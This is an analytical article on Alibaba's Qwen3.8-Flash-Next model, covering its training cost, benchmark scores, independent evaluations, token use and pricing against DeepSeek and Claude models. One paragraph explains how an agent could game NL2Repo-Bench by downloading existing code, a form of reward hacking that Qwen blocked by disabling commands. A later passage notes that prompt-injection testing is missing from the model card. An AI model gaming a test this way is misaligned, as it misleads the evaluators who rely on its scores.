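| Learning rate | 5 | 7 billion | 419 billion | 2.4 trillion tokens |
| Residual designs | 4 | 3 billion | 560 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Attention designs | 3 | 3 billion | 480 billion | 0.7 trillion tokens |
| Comparison runs for early training | 2 | about 6 billion | 276 billion | 0.6 trillion tokens |

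These 19 runs took about as much arithmetic as training Flash-Next on 7.8 trillion tokens. For comparison, Qwen trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion tokens in total. The table also leaves out the stress tests, most of the n-gram experiments, the runs used to fit the new formula and any failed attempts that Qwen didn't report.

Not all of this cost should count toward Flash-Next, because Qwen can use the findings for Qwen4 too. Qwen3.7-Plus must also have needed experiments, whose cost Qwen hasn't published. The ratio of the two models' total development costs could therefore be very different from the ratio for their final training runs.

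Memory requirements fell much less than the amount of arithmetic. Including the n-gram table, Flash-Next has 176 billion parameters, 44% as many as Qwen3.7-Plus. Training also takes more memory per parameter than running the finished model. The Adam optimizer, which Qwen used for the n-gram table, keeps two running averages for every parameter. If Qwen stored these averages and the parameters at four bytes each, the table alone would have taken about 600 gigabytes.

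The amount of arithmetic is also a poor measure of time when accelerators sit idle. After Qwen split up the matrices for Muon, each layer had around a hundred small ones to update, and starting these operations took longer than the arithmetic. Qwen fixed this by recording the whole sequence as a CUDA graph, which the accelerator can run without separate instructions for every operation. This saved time without changing the number of FLOPs.

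Alibaba also spends money on salaries, electricity, data preparation and the accelerators themselves. Deccan Chronicle reports that the company has pledged more than 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) over three years for AI development and infrastructure. One efficient training run is little evidence of how that total will change, especially if Alibaba uses the savings to train larger models.

### Did Qwen3-Next save as much time as arithmetic?

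Qwen3-Next saved far less training time than its reduction in arithmetic would suggest. For that model, Alibaba Cloud did publish a comparison of GPU hours, the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours they ran. It reported that Qwen3-Next needed less than 10% of the GPU hours that Qwen3-32B used, and 9.3% of the compute. Qwen3-Next also needed less than 80% of the GPU hours that Qwen3-30B-A3B used, an older mixture-of-experts model with the same number of activated parameters.

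Qwen3-Next trained on 15 trillion tokens from the 36-trillion-token Qwen3 dataset. Assuming that the two older models trained on the full dataset, the rule gives these ratios:

| Qwen3-Next compared with | Ratio of activated parameters | Ratio of tokens | Expected FLOPs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3/32 | 15/36 | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3/3 | 15/36 | 42% | less than 80% of GPU hours |

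The reported cost relative to Qwen3-32B was 2.4 times the calculated figure. If the second reported figure was close to 80%, it was about 1.9 times the calculated one. Alibaba Cloud doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that Qwen3-Next stores many more experts than Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the accelerators probably spent more time exchanging data. The code for its new layer types may also have been slower.

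The Star's *Alibaba releases record-setting next-generation Qwen3 model to cut costs by 90%* (2025) reported the earlier claim under much the same headline as the one for Flash-Next. The 2025 headline had a firmer basis because the earlier claim was about GPU hours, which track training cost much more closely than FLOPs do.

If Flash-Next had the same gap between arithmetic and time, it would have taken roughly 23% to 28% of its predecessor's GPU hours instead of 12%. The real gap may well be smaller, because Flash-Next and Qwen3.7-Plus are both mixture-of-experts models with Gated DeltaNet layers, and Flash-Next stores fewer parameters and uses larger batches, which help keep accelerators busy. But its four-branch residual stream moves more data than an ordinary one. Qwen could settle the question by publishing the GPU hours for both models, as it did for Qwen3-Next.

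## How well does it do on coding, agent and visual tasks?

Flash-Next is strong at coding and office work for a model that activates only 6 billion parameters. In Qwen's own tests, it beat Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 of the 16 benchmarks with scores for both models. Independent testers also rated it well, though it came only 24th in a ranking based on real users' sessions. It writes a lot to get these results, about 108,000 tokens per task in one evaluation, compared with 44,000 for Claude Sonnet 5.

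### What did Qwen report?

The model card, which Unsloth reproduces, compares the post-trained model with Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and two other Qwen models. The DeepSeek model has 284 billion parameters and activates 13 billion per token, about twice as many as Flash-Next does.

| Test and task | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
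| DeepSWE 1.1 (complete a software engineering task) | 58.7 | 42.2 | 16.5 | 54.4 | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (fix difficult problems in real software) | 62.5 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (fix problems in several programming languages) | 81.0 | 73.8 | 75.8 | – | 77.5 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (write a whole code project from a description) | 48.1 | 42.3 | 41.1 | 54.2 | 47.6 |
| CoWorkBench (finish long office jobs) | 73.9 | 70.7 | 65.1 | 45.1 | 68.2 |
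| JobBench (do professional job tasks) | 55.7 | 33.4 | 27.6 | 41.3 | 36.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam (complete very hard agent tasks) | 24.3 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 25.2 | – |
| Toolathlon Verified (choose and combine the right tools) | 73.5 | 67.1 | 50.6 | 70.3 | – |
| IFBench (obey explicit constraints) | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 62.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (answer graduate science questions) | 91.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
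| Humanity's Last Exam (answer expert questions in many subjects) | 35.9 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 40.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (solve programming contest problems) | 91.9 | 90.3 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

Flash-Next scores 6.1 points lower than DeepSeek's model on NL2Repo-Bench and 0.9 points lower on Agents' Last Exam. It scores lower than Opus 4.6 only on Humanity's Last Exam, by 4.1 points. The NL2Repo-Bench result suggests Flash-Next is better at repairing existing software than at writing a new project.

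Some of its wins are tiny. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the 0.4-point lead over Opus 4.6 is worth less than one question.

DeepSWE separates these models much better than SWE-bench Pro, which Alibaba quoted in its launch text. On SWE-bench Pro, all five models score within about nine points of one another, and Flash-Next leads Qwen3.8-27B by less than a point. On DeepSWE, Flash-Next leads Qwen3.8-27B by 16.5 points and scores more than three times as high as Qwen3.7-Plus.

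Flash-Next completed 24.3% of the tasks on one attempt at Agents' Last Exam, which SemiAnalysis describes as a set of tasks meant to stay too hard for current systems. SemiAnalysis's table mistakenly gives Flash-Next DeepSeek's score of 25.2.

### How well does it see and operate screens?

The card has a separate set of tests with images, video and screens. A dash means that Qwen gives no score.

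| Test and task | Flash-Next | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.7-Plus | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawEval-MM (use tools with images, at least one success in three tries) | 64.4 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 52.5 |
| RecreationBench (rebuild an application) | 49.9 | 47.1 | 30.2 | – |
| AndroidWorld (operate a phone) | 84.5 | 81.9 | 81.0 | 62.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operate a desktop computer, tasks fully solved) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.8 | – |
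| OSWorld 2.0 (with credit for partly solved tasks) | 52.3 | 48.0 | 21.5 | – |
| Vision2Web (build web pages from a visual design) | 64.0 | 62.9 | 42.1 | – |
| ERQA (reason about physical scenes, as a robot would need to) | 72.3 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 40.8 |
| LVBench (answer questions about long videos) | 76.6 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 63.0 |
| RealWorldQA (answer questions about everyday photographs) | 88.5 | 85.9 | 86.9 | 73.9 |
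| MathVision (solve mathematics problems with pictures) | 90.6 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 65.5 |
| CharXiv (interpret scientific charts) | 84.6 | 83.7 | 85.8 | 66.0 |

Flash-Next is much more dependable on a phone than on a desktop, completing 84.5% of AndroidWorld tasks but only 19.4% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks. It averaged about 41% of the available credit on the desktop tasks it did not finish. Half-finished desktop work can be more trouble than none, because someone has to find out where the model stopped.

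Flash-Next improved on Qwen3.7-Plus far more in tasks that require acting on visual input than in those that only require interpreting it. Its scores on video, photographs and visual math rose by less than two points, and its CharXiv score fell by 1.2 points. But it scored about 20 points higher at rebuilding applications and at making web pages, and it fully solved seven times as many of the desktop tasks.

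The mathematics and chart scores in the table were measured without a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write and run programs. With the tool, Flash-Next improves to 95.7 on MathVision and 90.6 on CharXiv, and Qwen3.8-27B improves by similar amounts. Qwen3.7-Plus gains almost nothing on charts and scores slightly lower on mathematics, so Qwen seems to have taught the 3.8 generation to use code on visual problems.

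### Where did the gains over Qwen3.7-Plus come from?

Much of the improvement probably came from post-training. Before that stage, the two base models' average scores were only 0.6 points apart. Afterwards, Flash-Next led on all twelve language tests and scored twice as high on JobBench.

Qwen3.8-27B is the best clue to the source of the gains. Its base model averaged about four points below Qwen3.7-Plus's base model, but after post-training it beat Qwen3.7-Plus on nine of the twelve language tests, including all four agent tests. The new architecture can't explain that, because Qwen3.8-27B has the older one. Two of the three tests it didn't win, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, depend heavily on knowledge, which a model acquires mostly in pre-training.

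Flash-Next also beats the 27B model by 22.3 points on JobBench, even though the two belong to the same generation. The extra parameters, the architecture or a different post-training recipe could each account for part of that lead, and Qwen has published no test that separates their effects.

### How did Qwen produce the scores?

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as on the model. For DeepSWE, Qwen used two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and the simpler mini-SWE-agent, and reported the higher score. Taking the higher score raises results a little even when the harnesses are equally good. If a model's true score were 55 in both, and each run typically varied by two points, the higher score would average about 56.

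The rule seems to apply to every model in the row, and Flash-Next's lead over the other Qwen models is far too large for the rule to explain. The 4.3-point lead over DeepSeek is less certain. Flash-Next did best with mini-SWE-agent, so it will probably score below 58.7 in Claude Code, but Qwen doesn't report that score.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro is weaker because the 9.1-point gap is between scores from two versions of the test. Qwen corrected faulty tasks and reran the other models on the new version using Claude Code, but it copied the officially published score for Opus 4.6.

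Correcting the tasks could raise a good model's score substantially, because a faulty task may reject a correct fix. If 15% of the original tasks had been impossible to pass, and Opus 4.6 solved the repaired ones at the same rate as the rest, its score would rise from 53.4 to about 62.8 and the gap would disappear. The card doesn't state how many tasks Qwen corrected. Flash-Next leads Opus 4.6 by 3.5 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, where the notes describe one harness for all models.

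CoWorkBench and RecreationBench are Qwen's own tests. Qwen chose the tasks and the marking scheme, and could have used similar tasks to guide training. Flash-Next beats DeepSeek by 28.8 points on CoWorkBench, the widest gap between the two on the card. On JobBench, which also tests professional work, the lead is half as large. The CoWorkBench gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how much better Flash-Next is at office work in general.

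NL2Repo-Bench asks models to write projects that already exist, so an agent could download the finished code and submit it. This would be reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. Qwen disabled commands that would fetch the project, such as "pip install" and "git clone". This makes the scores more believable, though a list of forbidden commands may not cover every way to get the code. Qwen doesn't report whether any model tried to cheat.

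OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.4 judged the web pages in Vision2Web. On MathVision, Qwen used one fixed prompt for its own model but tried two prompt formats for each rival and kept the better score, which gave the rivals a small advantage.

Qwen also chose which models to compare against. SemiAnalysis added another, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, using NVIDIA's published scores. Flash-Next is ahead on SWE-bench Multilingual (81.0 to 67.7), GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and 0.4 points behind on IFBench. Each company tested its own model in its own way, so only the SWE-bench Multilingual gap is large enough to be interesting.

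### Does it beat Opus 4.6 and come close to Opus 4.8?

Alibaba claimed in its launch text, which iFeng and Yangtse Evening Post carried, that Flash-Next surpasses Opus 4.6 and approaches Opus 4.8. The scores on the model card are consistent with the claim about Opus 4.6. Flash-Next beats it on all seven visual tests and on eight of the nine language tests that list scores for both models. The exception is Humanity's Last Exam, which Alibaba left out of the launch text. Qwen also gives no Opus score for six other tests, all of them agent tasks.

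The launch text emphasized the new model's leads over Opus 4.6 on visual tests, which by Qwen's figures were 22.5 points on AndroidWorld, 25.1 on MathVision and 31.5 on ERQA. Qwen3.7-Plus already led Opus 4.6 by 19.0, 24.8 and 29.0 points on the same tests, so most of each lead predates the new model.

The card contains no scores for Opus 4.8, so the claim about that model needs outside evidence. The model directory LLMBase lists an "intelligence" score of 55.8 for Flash-Next. It doesn't name the source, but the number fits the scale that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, used for its Intelligence Index in August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives Opus 4.8 a score of 57 on that index, while The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* puts both Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-Max at 56.

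"Close to Opus 4.8" was a fair description of Flash-Next's average on one index. Flash-Next also scored within about two points of Qwen3.8-Max on that index, though Max activates 16 times as many parameters. Flash-Next may be nearly as good as Max, or the August index may not have separated strong models well.

Neither Opus model was Anthropic's best by then, as Anthropic had followed Opus 4.6 with 4.7, 4.8 and Opus 5. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 led GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, with a rating of 1,852. Anthropic had moved further ahead by November, when Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, at three effort settings. In December, a claim that Flash-Next "beats Claude Opus" therefore refers to an old version of Opus.

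### What did Artificial Analysis find?

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so its results are more useful than the model card for comparing models from different companies. In September 2026, its page *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* listed Flash-Next at 40 and Sonnet 5 at 32 on version 4.3 of the index. Sonnet 5, released in June, belongs to Anthropic's middle tier, below Opus.

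| Test | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.3 | 40 | 32 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work by an agent, rating) | 1,587 | 1,178 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, rating) | 1,647 | 1,308 |
| AutomationBench-AA (jobs in business software) | 56% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 (coding and command-line tasks) | 25% | 5% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51% | 54% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 38% | 36% |
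| GDP.pdf (professional documents, every requirement met) | 16% | 9% |
| CritPt (physics reasoning) | 11% | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience (factual reliability, from −100 to 100) | −10 | −4 |
| AA-LCR v1.1 (reasoning over long texts) | 80% | 77% |

Flash-Next's biggest leads are on the agent tests, which matches Qwen's own results. If GDPval-AA ratings follow the usual Elo formula from chess, Flash-Next's 339-point lead would mean that judges prefer its work about 88% of the time. By the same formula, judges would prefer Opus 5's work to Flash-Next's about three times in four, assuming the scale didn't change between August and September. Sonnet 5 is better at scientific programming and physics.

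Artificial Analysis measured 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly more than the 35.9% on Qwen's model card, so Qwen doesn't seem to have inflated that score.

The comparison with Sonnet 5 has a limit. Artificial Analysis ran it at high effort, which may not be its strongest setting.

Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing its tests with harder ones. Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0420*. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* gives it 34 on version 4.3, one point less than DeepSeek's July model. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* listed the same, unchanged model at 20 on version 5.0.2.

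Flash-Next's apparent fall from about 56 in August to 40 in September is therefore not evidence about its quality. On version 4.3, it scored five points higher than DeepSeek's model and six higher than Qwen3.8-27B.

### How often does it get facts wrong?

AA-Omniscience rewards a model for correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for declining to answer. Flash-Next's score of −10 means it gave about ten more wrong answers than right ones per 100 questions. A model could get this score by answering 30 correctly, getting 40 wrong and declining 30, or by answering 45 correctly and getting 55 wrong.

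Sonnet 5 also scored below zero, at −4, but Flash-Next's result is still a reason not to use it as a reference work without a search tool. Its strong scores on GPQA Diamond are consistent with this, because GPQA is multiple-choice and a good guess earns credit, whereas a model can do well on AA-Omniscience only if it also recognises what it doesn't know.

### Why does it use so many tokens?

Flash-Next wrote an average of 108,000 tokens per task in the September evaluation, about two and a half times as many as Sonnet 5. Two thirds of those tokens were reasoning. The other 36,000 were more than double the 16,000 that Sonnet 5 wrote outside its reasoning.

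| Per task | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 108,000 | 44,000 |
| Reasoning tokens among them | 72,000 | 28,000 |
| Time | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |

The two models generate text at similar speeds, 54 and 60 tokens a second, so most of the difference in time comes from how much they write. Flash-Next's price per token is low enough that its longer output still costs less. The 24 minutes hardly matter for a job that runs overnight, but they matter a lot to someone waiting at a desk.

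The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8-Max also works at length, taking 64 steps per task on GDPval-AA, up from 14 for its predecessor, while its rating rose by 468 points. Qwen appears to have trained this generation to keep checking and revising its work, and Flash-Next probably does the same.

Users can choose between three levels of reasoning effort or turn reasoning off, but they should expect worse results with less reasoning. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Qwen3.8-27B scored 34 at the highest level, 28 at medium, 26 at low and 22 without reasoning. Qwen warns in the model card that less reasoning doesn't always save time on agent tasks, since a model that thinks too little makes more mistakes and has to try again.

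The card's benchmark tables don't include token use, so readers can't weigh it against the scores. A model that scores a few points higher but uses twice as many tokens may not be the better choice.

### How does it do with real users?

Arena, a company that ranks AI models based on their use on its website, added Flash-Next to its Agent Arena on 31 August. The model came 24th overall and seventh among open models, after more than 8,700 sessions. A snapshot on the website Tabbit shows 59 models in Agent Arena a week later.

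Agent Arena tests models on work that people bring to the site, such as software engineering and financial analysis. Arena compares models the way a medical trial compares treatments, estimating how much each one improves the outcome of a session. It estimated a net improvement of 2.4% for Flash-Next.

| Signal in Agent Arena | Flash-Next |
|---|---|
| Confirmed Success | +12.3% |
| Bash Recovery | +2.9% |
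| Steerability | −1.1% |
| Praise vs. Complaint | −1.6% |
| Net improvement | +2.4% |

Arena also found no problem with tool hallucination, in which a model invents a tool or the result of using one. If tool hallucination counts as zero, the net figure is close to a plain average of the signals, so nearly all of the gain comes from confirmed successes. Judging by the names of the other signals, users found the model effective but slightly less pleasant to work with and harder to redirect.

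Flash-Next's exact rank means little. Tabbit's snapshot lists a margin of error of 1.92 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model with about 10,100 sessions, and Flash-Next's is probably similar. So DeepSeek V4 Flash, which ranks sixth among open models with a net improvement of 3%, may be no better than Flash-Next.

Opus 4.6 had a net improvement of 8.1% in Agent Arena's first ranking, which seems to contradict Alibaba's claim, although that ranking covered an earlier and weaker group of models. DeepSeek V4 Flash was at −5.1% there, before DeepSeek's July update. The two rankings don't show whether Flash-Next or Opus 4.6 is more useful in practice, but they are a reason to doubt that the 19-point lead on JobBench would carry over to everyday work.

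A much smaller coding test, KingBench, suggests that Flash-Next is weak at web interfaces and 3D graphics. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, reports in *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next Benchmarks* that the model scored 56 out of 80, while GLM 5.3 Flash, a rival from Z.ai, scored 63. Almost the whole gap came from those two areas, and both models had perfect scores in mathematics and agent pipelines. Qwen's Vision2Web result doesn't rule out such a weakness, because Qwen compared Flash-Next only with its own models on that test.

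### Are there results for the paid model, or for safety?

Qwen's model card has no separate scores for the paid Qwen3.8-Flash. The leads over Opus 4.6 that Alibaba quoted for Flash at launch match Flash-Next's scores on the card. Artificial Analysis and Arena also list their results under Flash-Next.

The card doesn't report any safety results either, such as how often Flash-Next refuses dangerous requests or how easily a user can talk it out of refusing. Nor does it report results for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to take control of an agent that reads it. That is a notable gap because Alibaba advertises how well the model operates phones and computers.

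Of the independent tests above, AA-Omniscience covers false answers and Agent Arena covers invented tools, but neither tests what the model does when someone asks for help with a crime or plants a malicious instruction. A company that downloads the weights would have to test for both itself before giving the model access to email, files or a payment system.

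## How cheap is it to use, and how does that compare with rivals?

Qwen3.8-Flash costs 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 2.7 yuan per million output tokens in China, or $0.15 and $0.47 abroad. Alibaba advertised it as costing as little as a third as much as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. That was true only during seven hours each weekday, and only for output and new input, not for input the server had already processed. In Artificial Analysis's tests, a task cost $0.37 with Flash-Next and $1.79 with Claude Sonnet 5, a much smaller gap than the one between their prices per token.

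### What does Alibaba charge?

Alibaba's launch prices were higher. On launch night Yicai reported prices of 1 yuan for input and 3 yuan for output, and customers abroad were to pay $0.16 and $0.47. The Chinese price lasted about a day, and Daily News' *Alibaba Cloud Lowers Pricing for Qwen3.8-Flash Model on Bailian Platform* dates the cut to 27 August. Wallstreetcn's *实测比DeepSeek便宜的Qwen 3.8 Flash，卷飞了*, a hands-on review on a Chinese financial news site, gave the new prices shortly afterwards and reported that the API was open. The reviewer spent less than one yuan having the model turn a long product document into four social media posts and a messy meeting transcript into a summary, a table and an email.

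| Yuan per million tokens | Beijing | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.8 | 1.094 |
| Cached input | 0.1 | 0.117 |
| Output | 2.7 | 3.427 |

Customers in Frankfurt, Virginia and Hong Kong can choose between the two price levels, according to Alibaba Cloud. A "Global" deployment costs the same as in Beijing. A regional one costs the same as in Singapore, which is 37% more for input and 27% more for output. The regional option presumably keeps the processing inside the region, which some companies need for legal reasons.

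Cached input is text at the start of a request that the server has already processed. Developers can also pay 1.25 yuan per million tokens to store a text explicitly, then 0.1 yuan per million each time they reuse it. This saves money from the first reuse, because storing a million tokens and reusing them once costs 1.35 yuan, while sending them twice at the normal price costs 1.6 yuan.

The cache prices seem unchanged since launch. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* gives examples in which storing a text costs 125% of the input price and reading it back costs 10%. The cache prices of 1.25 and 0.1 yuan match those percentages only if the input price is 1 yuan. So Alibaba apparently cut the price of new input but not the cache prices, even though agents depend on the cache most.

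Long inputs carry no surcharge. Most of Alibaba's cheaper models charge a higher price per token for the whole request once it passes a certain length.

| Input / output price in yuan, Beijing | Up to 32,000 input tokens | 32,000–256,000 | 256,000–1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 1.2 / 4.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (before a temporary 20% discount) | 2 / 8 | 2 / 8 | 6 / 24 |

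At list price, reading a 300,000-token codebase costs 0.24 yuan with Qwen3.8-Flash and 1.80 yuan with Qwen3.7-Plus. But Qwen3.8-Flash costs more than the previous Flash for any request under 256,000 tokens, and four times as much for short inputs. Someone who sorts thousands of brief customer emails a day should at least try the old model first.

Customers who can wait for their results pay half price for batch requests in Beijing, though they can't combine this with the cache discount.

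### Is it really a third of DeepSeek's price?

The claim comes from Alibaba's launch text. Wallstreetcn's launch-night bulletin carried it as "as little as 1/3" of the price of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without saying which of DeepSeek's prices it meant. DeepSeek had two. On 17 August it had started charging twice as much at busy times, and Internet Info Agency (2026) lists the prices in yuan:

| Yuan per million tokens | Qwen3.8-Flash at launch | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, peak | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off-peak |
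|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Output | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Cached input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

(The launch price for cached input is inferred from Alibaba's 10% rule.)

Qwen3.8-Flash cost exactly a third as much as DeepSeek's model at peak times, which matches Alibaba's figure, and two thirds as much off-peak. But its cached input cost the same as DeepSeek's at peak times and twice as much off-peak.

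Peak hours run from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* limits them to weekdays, so they cover 35 of the week's 168 hours. Alibaba announced its model at about 20:40 on a Wednesday, outside peak hours, so the comparison did not apply that night. The comparison is still fair for a Chinese company whose staff use the model during office hours. A developer in California would be asleep for some of DeepSeek's peak hours and could schedule large jobs around the others.

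The price comparison depends even more on the date than on the hour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output until mid-August, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If Qwen3.8-Flash had launched two weeks earlier at the same price, it would have cost 14% more than DeepSeek-V4-Flash for input and 68% more for output.

Alibaba's price cut on 27 August brought its price to slightly below a third of DeepSeek's peak price. DeepSeek then responded with a new model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices of $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input, all of which double at peak times. The off-peak price for new input matches Alibaba's price abroad, while off-peak cached input costs less than a fifth of Alibaba's $0.016.

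### What does a whole task cost?

Suppose an agent reads a million tokens and writes 100,000. If all the input is new, Qwen3.8-Flash costs

1 × $0.15 + 0.1 × $0.47 = $0.197

at the price abroad. If the server has 90% of the input in its cache, the cost falls to

0.9 × $0.016 + 0.1 × $0.15 + 0.1 × $0.47 = $0.076

The second case is closer to how agents work. At every step, an agent resends its whole history to the model (the instructions, the files it has read and the results of its tools), and only the latest addition is new. An agent that takes 100 steps with an average history of 100,000 tokens therefore sends ten million tokens of input. The last column shows a job of that size, with 95% of the input cached and the same 100,000 tokens of output.

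| Cost in US cents | 1 million in, all new | 1 million in, 90% cached | 10 million in, 95% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 19.7 | 7.6 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, peak | 57.2 | 18.9 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off-peak | 28.6 | 9.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, peak | 42.0 | 15.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | 21.0 | 7.8 | 16.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 300 | 138 | 390 |

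In the first column, Qwen3.8-Flash is the cheapest at any hour. In the last column, both DeepSeek models cost less than it does off-peak, with V4.1-Flash 40% cheaper. The per-token prices are the same in every column, but the cheapest model depends on how much of the input is cached and how much the agent reads for every token it writes. Advertisements that quote only input and output prices leave out both factors.

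The table also assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens for a job, but models differ. Artificial Analysis measures the actual cost of its tasks at international prices. It lists an average price per million tokens of $0.0882 for Flash-Next and $1.54 for Sonnet 5, which makes Flash-Next 17 times cheaper per token. (Both prices match a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output.) Per task, Flash-Next is only 4.8 times cheaper, at $0.37 against $1.79.

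Flash-Next generates about two and a half times as much output, which explains part of the difference, but its 108,000 output tokens cost only five cents at $0.47 per million. The other 32 cents must have gone on input. That would buy about two million tokens if none were cached, or 20 million if all were. The same calculation for Sonnet 5 gives between 0.7 and 6.8 million input tokens. If the two models had similar shares of cached input, Flash-Next processed about three times as much input per task, probably because it took more steps or carried a longer history through each one.

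Even so, a higher score on the same index at a fifth of the cost is a very good deal for anyone who can accept the longer wait.

### Were prices falling or rising in 2026?

AI token prices rose early in 2026 and then fell, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). DeepSeek cut the price of its larger V4-Pro model by 75% in late May, and in June Tencent Cloud halved what it charged for MiniMax-M3, a model from another Chinese company. Analysts attributed the fall to better technology and stronger competition. An unnamed industry insider told the newspaper that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity.

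Jiang (2026) reported in *AI for less* that analysts thought companies were racing to win market share by offering discounts. The analysts expected more price cuts because the models were becoming more alike and cheaper to serve.

DeepSeek, by contrast, then raised its prices in August, taking V4-Flash's output price from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak times, Fortune (2026) reported. APIYI (2026), which resells access to models, warned customers not to mistake the off-peak price of $0.66 for a discount, because it was still 2.4 times the old price.

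Charging more at busy hours makes most sense for a company that runs short of computing capacity then. DeepSeek still seemed to be short in November, when TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) appeared beside a headline about DeepSeek users hitting chat limits because of capacity constraints. This is decent evidence that scarce hardware was keeping some prices up, but it doesn't show whether the shortage was of accelerators, memory or something else. DeepSeek kept the peak rate when it cut its prices again with V4.1-Flash.

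Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Flash nine days after DeepSeek raised its prices, which made the new model look cheaper by comparison. At almost the same time, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3, and halved that price for two weeks. Wallstreetcn calculated that the temporary price was a fortieth of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8, and said the Chinese price war was getting fiercer. Alibaba cut its own price a day later, possibly in response to Z.ai's offer, though the timing is the only evidence for that.

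American companies were also changing their pricing plans. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported that OpenAI would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that Anthropic had dropped a planned increase for Sonnet 5. Liu attributes both decisions to Chinese competition, though falling costs could also explain part of them.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an article adapted from the Chinese publication LatePost, reports that Chinese labs cut prices by as much as 99% over six months, but that at least one lab is betting it can charge a top price for a leading model.

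In November Alibaba lowered the price of its flagship. In Beijing, Qwen4-Max costs 10 yuan for input and 30 yuan for output, one sixth less than the 12 and 36 yuan for Qwen3.8-Max. In Singapore the cut was 27%. TechNode reports that the average cost of a task on Work360, Alibaba's own test, fell from 26.58 yuan to 11.16. The Beijing price cut alone would have reduced it only to about 22 yuan, which suggests that Qwen4-Max used roughly half as many tokens and that this saved customers far more than the lower price did. Alibaba did not change the price of Qwen3.8-Flash, which still costs less than a tenth as much per token as Qwen4-Max.

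Chinese regulators dislike price wars. On 20 September Shu Wei, a vice minister at the State Administration for Market Regulation, promised to investigate the costs and inspect the prices of firms that engage in "malicious low-price competition". Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026) reports this as a five-year policy for the whole economy, and Shu's remarks were not aimed at AI. If regulators did apply the policy to AI companies, it would matter whether their prices cover their costs.

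### Does the architecture explain the price?

The architecture makes the model cheap enough to serve that Alibaba may well be covering its running costs. But the architecture doesn't determine the exact price, which Alibaba changed after one day without changing the model. DeepSeek's price increase in August shows even more clearly that prices can change independently of running costs, because V4-Flash was the same model before and after.

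The best evidence on cost comes from outside Alibaba. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that serving Flash-Next on NVIDIA's B300 accelerators costs between $0.008 and $0.012 per million tokens in agent workloads, depending on how fast each user's text has to arrive. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* gives a later figure of $0.004 on the newer GB300 system. Alibaba's lowest price abroad is $0.016 per million tokens, for cached input, so on those machines it would cover the cost of serving the model even if customers sent only cached text.

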